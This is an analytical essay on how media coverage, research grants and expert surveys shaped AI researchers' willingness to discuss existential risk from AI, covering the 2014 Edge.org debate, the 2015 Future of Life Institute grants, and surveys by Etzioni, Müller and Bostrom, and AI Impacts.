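Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, compared belief in superintelligence to a religion, with an end of days and a priesthood that owns the biggest computers. He asked readers to imagine swarms of cheap 3D-printed drones that kill people. He argued that it hardly matters whether teenagers or an AI sent them, so society should worry about the drones. This assumes that the AI would be no harder to stop than the teenagers, which people who worry about superintelligence deny.

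Other contributors also attacked weak arguments. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the warnings rested on Moore's law, the trend towards faster computer chips. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why clever robots would want to depose their masters and accused those who were worried of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. The technology writer Kevin Kelly couldn't see what a program would gain by making itself impossible to alter.

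The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's employer, replied to the Edge.org contributors within days. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) suggested that they probably hadn't had time to read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose argument doesn't depend on Moore's law or on AI being malicious. Instrumental convergence is a counterargument to Pinker, and also to Kelly, because a system is more likely to achieve its goal if nobody changes that goal.

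Stuart Russell then replied on Edge, agreeing that many arguments for AI danger were unconvincing, including those about Moore's law and machines that spontaneously turn evil. But he thought many of the contributors had answered those arguments and ignored the better ones. He explained that a system told to optimise a few things will often push everything else to extremes, including things people care about. He wanted the field to change its aim from building intelligence to building intelligence that provably shares human values.

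The exchange shows that very well-read people could know about the warnings without knowing the argument behind them. It is poor evidence of embarrassment, because Smolin and Pinker didn't work on AI and so had no field to defend, and Lanier had already published an attack on similar ideas in 2000. The coverage gave him an occasion to repeat that opinion.

### Mars and the Luddites

Andrew Ng is a better test because he led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. Early in 2015 a reporter asked him about Musk's and Hawking's warnings. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he answered that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he had no idea how to work productively on either now and was more worried about jobs.

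The comparison became famous, and Ng reused it. Fortune (2016) reported that at a conference in March 2016 he applied it to "killer robots" and added that he didn't mind other people forming committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he applied it to "evil superintelligence" and pointed out that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

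Ng seems to be keeping his distance from the subject, but he also gave reasons, and a researcher who believed them would have avoided it even without feeling embarrassed. His point about timing is serious, but his comparison to overpopulation on Mars is weaker on warning time. A Martian city would fill up slowly and visibly, while Bostrom worries that people might get only one chance to give a very capable system the right goal. Ng also argued against the version of the danger that headlines had made familiar. Each time, he dismissed evil machines or killer robots, but Russell didn't believe in evil machines either.

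In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) gave its mock Luddite Award to Musk, Hawking and other AI "alarmists". ITIF (2016) reported that they had won 27% of a public vote, ahead of nine other nominees, including states that had banned red-light cameras. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, feared that doomsday talk would scare policymakers and the public out of supporting research, but conceded that few people invested as much in AI as Musk did.

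The Luddite Award shows that people publicly mocked the warnings, but not that the mockery changed any researcher's mind. Not all computer scientists approved of it. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, published on a blog of the main American computing society, called the whole idea "dumb". Musk and Hawking could laugh the award off, but a young researcher looking for a permanent job might not have been able to.

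Rahtz repeats a story that a speaker told at a conference in January 2017. A postdoc studied AI risk in secret so that his professor wouldn't find out, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Rahtz got the story from another participant's notes, and it may have been embellished in the retelling. It also doesn't mention newspapers. Researchers might have avoided the subject anyway because, as Lanier reminded his readers, earlier bursts of grand talk about AI had ended in disappointment and lost funding.

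### The grants of 2015

After Musk's gift in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited researchers to apply for grants. Nearly 300 did, and 37 projects received a total of about $7 million. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later became the main funder of the Tarbell Center, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its account of the grant, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), calls the round the first set of grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

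Some of the winners were firmly mainstream AI researchers. Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main professional association, received a grant to study how a system can recognise unfamiliar situations. He told Etopia News (2015), a personal blog, that the association welcomed the programme and that many recipients were members. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received a grant for work on systems that explain their decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), both discussed the programme on public radio with Max Tegmark, so the grants also gave reporters new experts to interview.

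The press did less to make the work respectable. Fortune (2015) called the grants another of Musk's "far-out projects", alongside a plan to shoot capsules of passengers through tunnels. The funder and at least one recipient distanced themselves from the coverage. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Tegmark complained that the Terminator scenario distracted people from the real issues. One project in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* was a Washington summit on AI and jobs, which the applicants offered as an alternative to "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts" in the mainstream media.

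Coverage may not have led to Musk's gift. He had recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014, before most of the headlines, and many of them were about him. His worry probably caused both the coverage and the gift.

It is also hard to say how many minds the grants changed. A researcher who needs funding may describe old work in new words to get it, and Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. Some applicants told it they had considered withdrawing because the proposals were long and the grants small, and some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out. Deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, was somewhat under-represented.

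The programme may have done more for people who were already convinced than for people who weren't. The impressive later careers of some people involved don't prove that it changed their minds. Paul Christiano, who led one of the projects, later ran safety research on language models at OpenAI and then became head of AI safety at an American government institute, but he had been writing about the problem for years before the grant. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the applications, so he was also already interested.

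In *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), Katja Grace announced that her research group had received a small grant of $49,310, enough to keep a part-time researcher for another year. AI Impacts went on to run the surveys that reporters now quote most often when they write about what AI researchers believe.

### Two surveys and two headlines

A reporter who can't judge the argument will naturally ask what the experts think. At first people answered with lists of names. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, by Scott Alexander, who had satirised the coverage in 2014, responded to someone else's list of sceptics by naming prominent researchers who had voiced concern. Such lists can show that worried experts exist, but not how common they are.

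A survey can measure expert opinion if enough experts answer. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published one in 2014, and the four groups they approached included the 100 most cited living AI researchers. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, published another in *MIT Technology Review*. He presented it as a refutation of Bostrom, under a headline that began "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

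| | Müller and Bostrom, most cited group | Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 100 researchers | 193 fellows of the main AI association |
| Answers | 29 | 80 |
| Kind of AI | Does most human jobs at least as well as a typical person | Much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field |
| When? | Median answers: 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 | Within 10 years, 0%; in 10–25 years, 7.5%; in more than 25 years, 67.5%; never, 25% |
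| Good or bad for humanity? | Average probabilities included 40% for "on balance good" and 8% for existential catastrophe | Not asked |

The figures on harm come from the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, by MIRI's director at the time. Etzioni's figures come from AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

Etzioni's survey asked experts only for a date, but he used their answers to support a headline about whether AI was a threat. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so not a threat. Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years", found himself counted among the experts who weren't worried.

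Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked his respondents about harm, and that more than half of them saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They also argued that a danger can matter even if it is far off. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should ignore the worst risks of climate change too. Experts can also misjudge how far off a development is. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

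They were right that the two sets of dates mostly agree. Somebody who expected human-level AI in 2050 would have expected superintelligence no earlier, and so would have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran and where Dafoe was an associate, noted that their longer analysis had found the two surveys' results similar. The 20 people who answered "never" fit less well, because they were a quarter of respondents and Bostrom's dates wouldn't lead anyone to expect so many. Also, "more than half" of 29 people can be as few as 15.

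The same 80 answers could support opposite headlines. Combining "never" with "more than 25 years" gives 92.5% who thought superintelligence was far off or impossible. Combining "more than 25 years" with the earlier dates gives 75% who expected it eventually, and Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could have announced that most experts think it inevitable. The largest group, the 54 people who answered "more than 25 years", counts toward both majorities. It could include both Ng, who spoke of hundreds of years, and someone who expected superintelligence in 2042 and was terrified.

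Both articles also circulated under other headlines. AI Impacts recorded Etzioni's as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which is milder. It recorded the reply's as "Yes, the Experts Are Worried", which is bolder than "Yes, We Are Worried" because Dafoe and Russell knew their own views but had much less basis for speaking for the experts.

In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and maintained that people should judge the risk by data. He and Russell disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Etzioni told the website Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 to 100 years. They disagreed about whether a danger that far off was worth working on now, a question that neither survey included.

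### Surveys since 2016

AI Impacts asked both kinds of question, and repeated them. Its respondents had published at leading AI conferences.

| | 2016 | Summer 2022 | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
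| Year by which AI has an even chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The wording of survey questions also affected experts' answers. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control the AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. A reporter could accurately cite either number as what researchers believe.

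The repeated questions are more useful, because their wording stayed much the same. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the heaviest coverage of extinction up to that point all came between the last two surveys. If coverage strongly influenced researchers, their answers in the autumn 2023 survey should reflect it. They did bring their forecasts forward by 13 years, but neither their median probability of disaster nor their support for safety research changed. That support had risen by 20 points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

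Each survey had different respondents, though, and most of those invited didn't answer. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences. A median can stay at 5% while opinions around it spread out, and many people may choose 5% to mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

More than 100 professors of AI, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023. The signatures don't show how likely the signatories thought extinction was, since someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed in good conscience, and nobody counted the researchers who declined. But the organisers wrote that people still found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to make it easier. If they were right, some people were still embarrassed to raise those risks after nine years of coverage.

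Bart Selman, who had complained in 2015 about the press's obsession with superintelligence, also signed. He may have changed his mind, or he may always have thought the risk deserved some attention and disliked only the headlines.

"Pacing the Frontier", an employees' letter of July 2026, also omits the views of everyone who chose not to sign, as the statement does. People who work at AI companies don't depend on newspapers to find out what the systems can do. Their views are therefore harder to attribute to news coverage, although they also read about their industry.

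### More news or better machines?

Researchers could have become more worried because AI improved, regardless of news coverage. Russell wrote in his 2014 reply on Edge that senior researchers were noticeably more optimistic about progress than a few years earlier, and correspondingly more concerned about the risks. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he too talked about the technology rather than anything he had read, telling the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did.

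People don't always know why they changed their minds, and few will say that a headline persuaded them. Still, researchers' experience with new AI systems seems to explain the survey results better than news coverage does. The forecasts that moved most in 2023 were about what AI would be able to do, which researchers could judge by using those systems. It is harder to explain why the median estimate of the risk of disaster stayed the same when researchers expected advanced AI sooner. Perhaps they thought that safety work was keeping up, or perhaps their opinion about disaster never depended much on dates.

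Coverage is still a plausible cause of both the embarrassment researchers once felt about AI risk and the respectability the subject has gained since. Better AI doesn't explain why a postdoc would once have hidden his interest in AI risk from his professor, but it might explain why fewer researchers would feel the need to hide it today, since a worry about machines that people use every day sounds less like science fiction.

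Separating these causes would require following the same researchers over time. Someone could have asked them every six months since 2014 how likely they thought a disaster was, which systems they had used and what they had read. AI improved at different times in different specialties, while everyone could read the same newspapers. In an invented example, the share of worried researchers rises from 20% to 40% among people who work on language and from 20% to 30% among people who work on robot arms. Coverage can't easily explain the extra 10 points among the language researchers. It might explain the 10 points that both groups share, but so might the roboticists' own experience with ChatGPT.

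People who tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 would make a cleaner comparison, because they saw the system months before anyone could write about it. If their worry jumped when they first used it, the system was the cause, but if it jumped in the spring, along with everyone else's, the coverage and their colleagues' reaction are more likely causes.

Embarrassment should make researchers say different things in public than in private. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of a sample to answer anonymously and the other half to answer under their names, and repeating the survey after each wave of coverage. If the named half always sounded less worried, and the difference grew after a month of coverage illustrated with Terminator pictures, the pictures would have made researchers less willing to voice concern publicly, even if nobody's real opinion had changed.

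Somebody could still test whether the grants led people to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's money paid for proposals that would otherwise have narrowly missed out, and others must have narrowly missed out anyway. The two groups of applicants were probably about equally good, so if the funded group were much more likely to be working on AI safety ten years later, the money was probably the reason. With so few people in each group, only a large difference would be detectable. The funders know who the unsuccessful applicants were, but Open Philanthropy said at the time that it couldn't publish rejected proposals.
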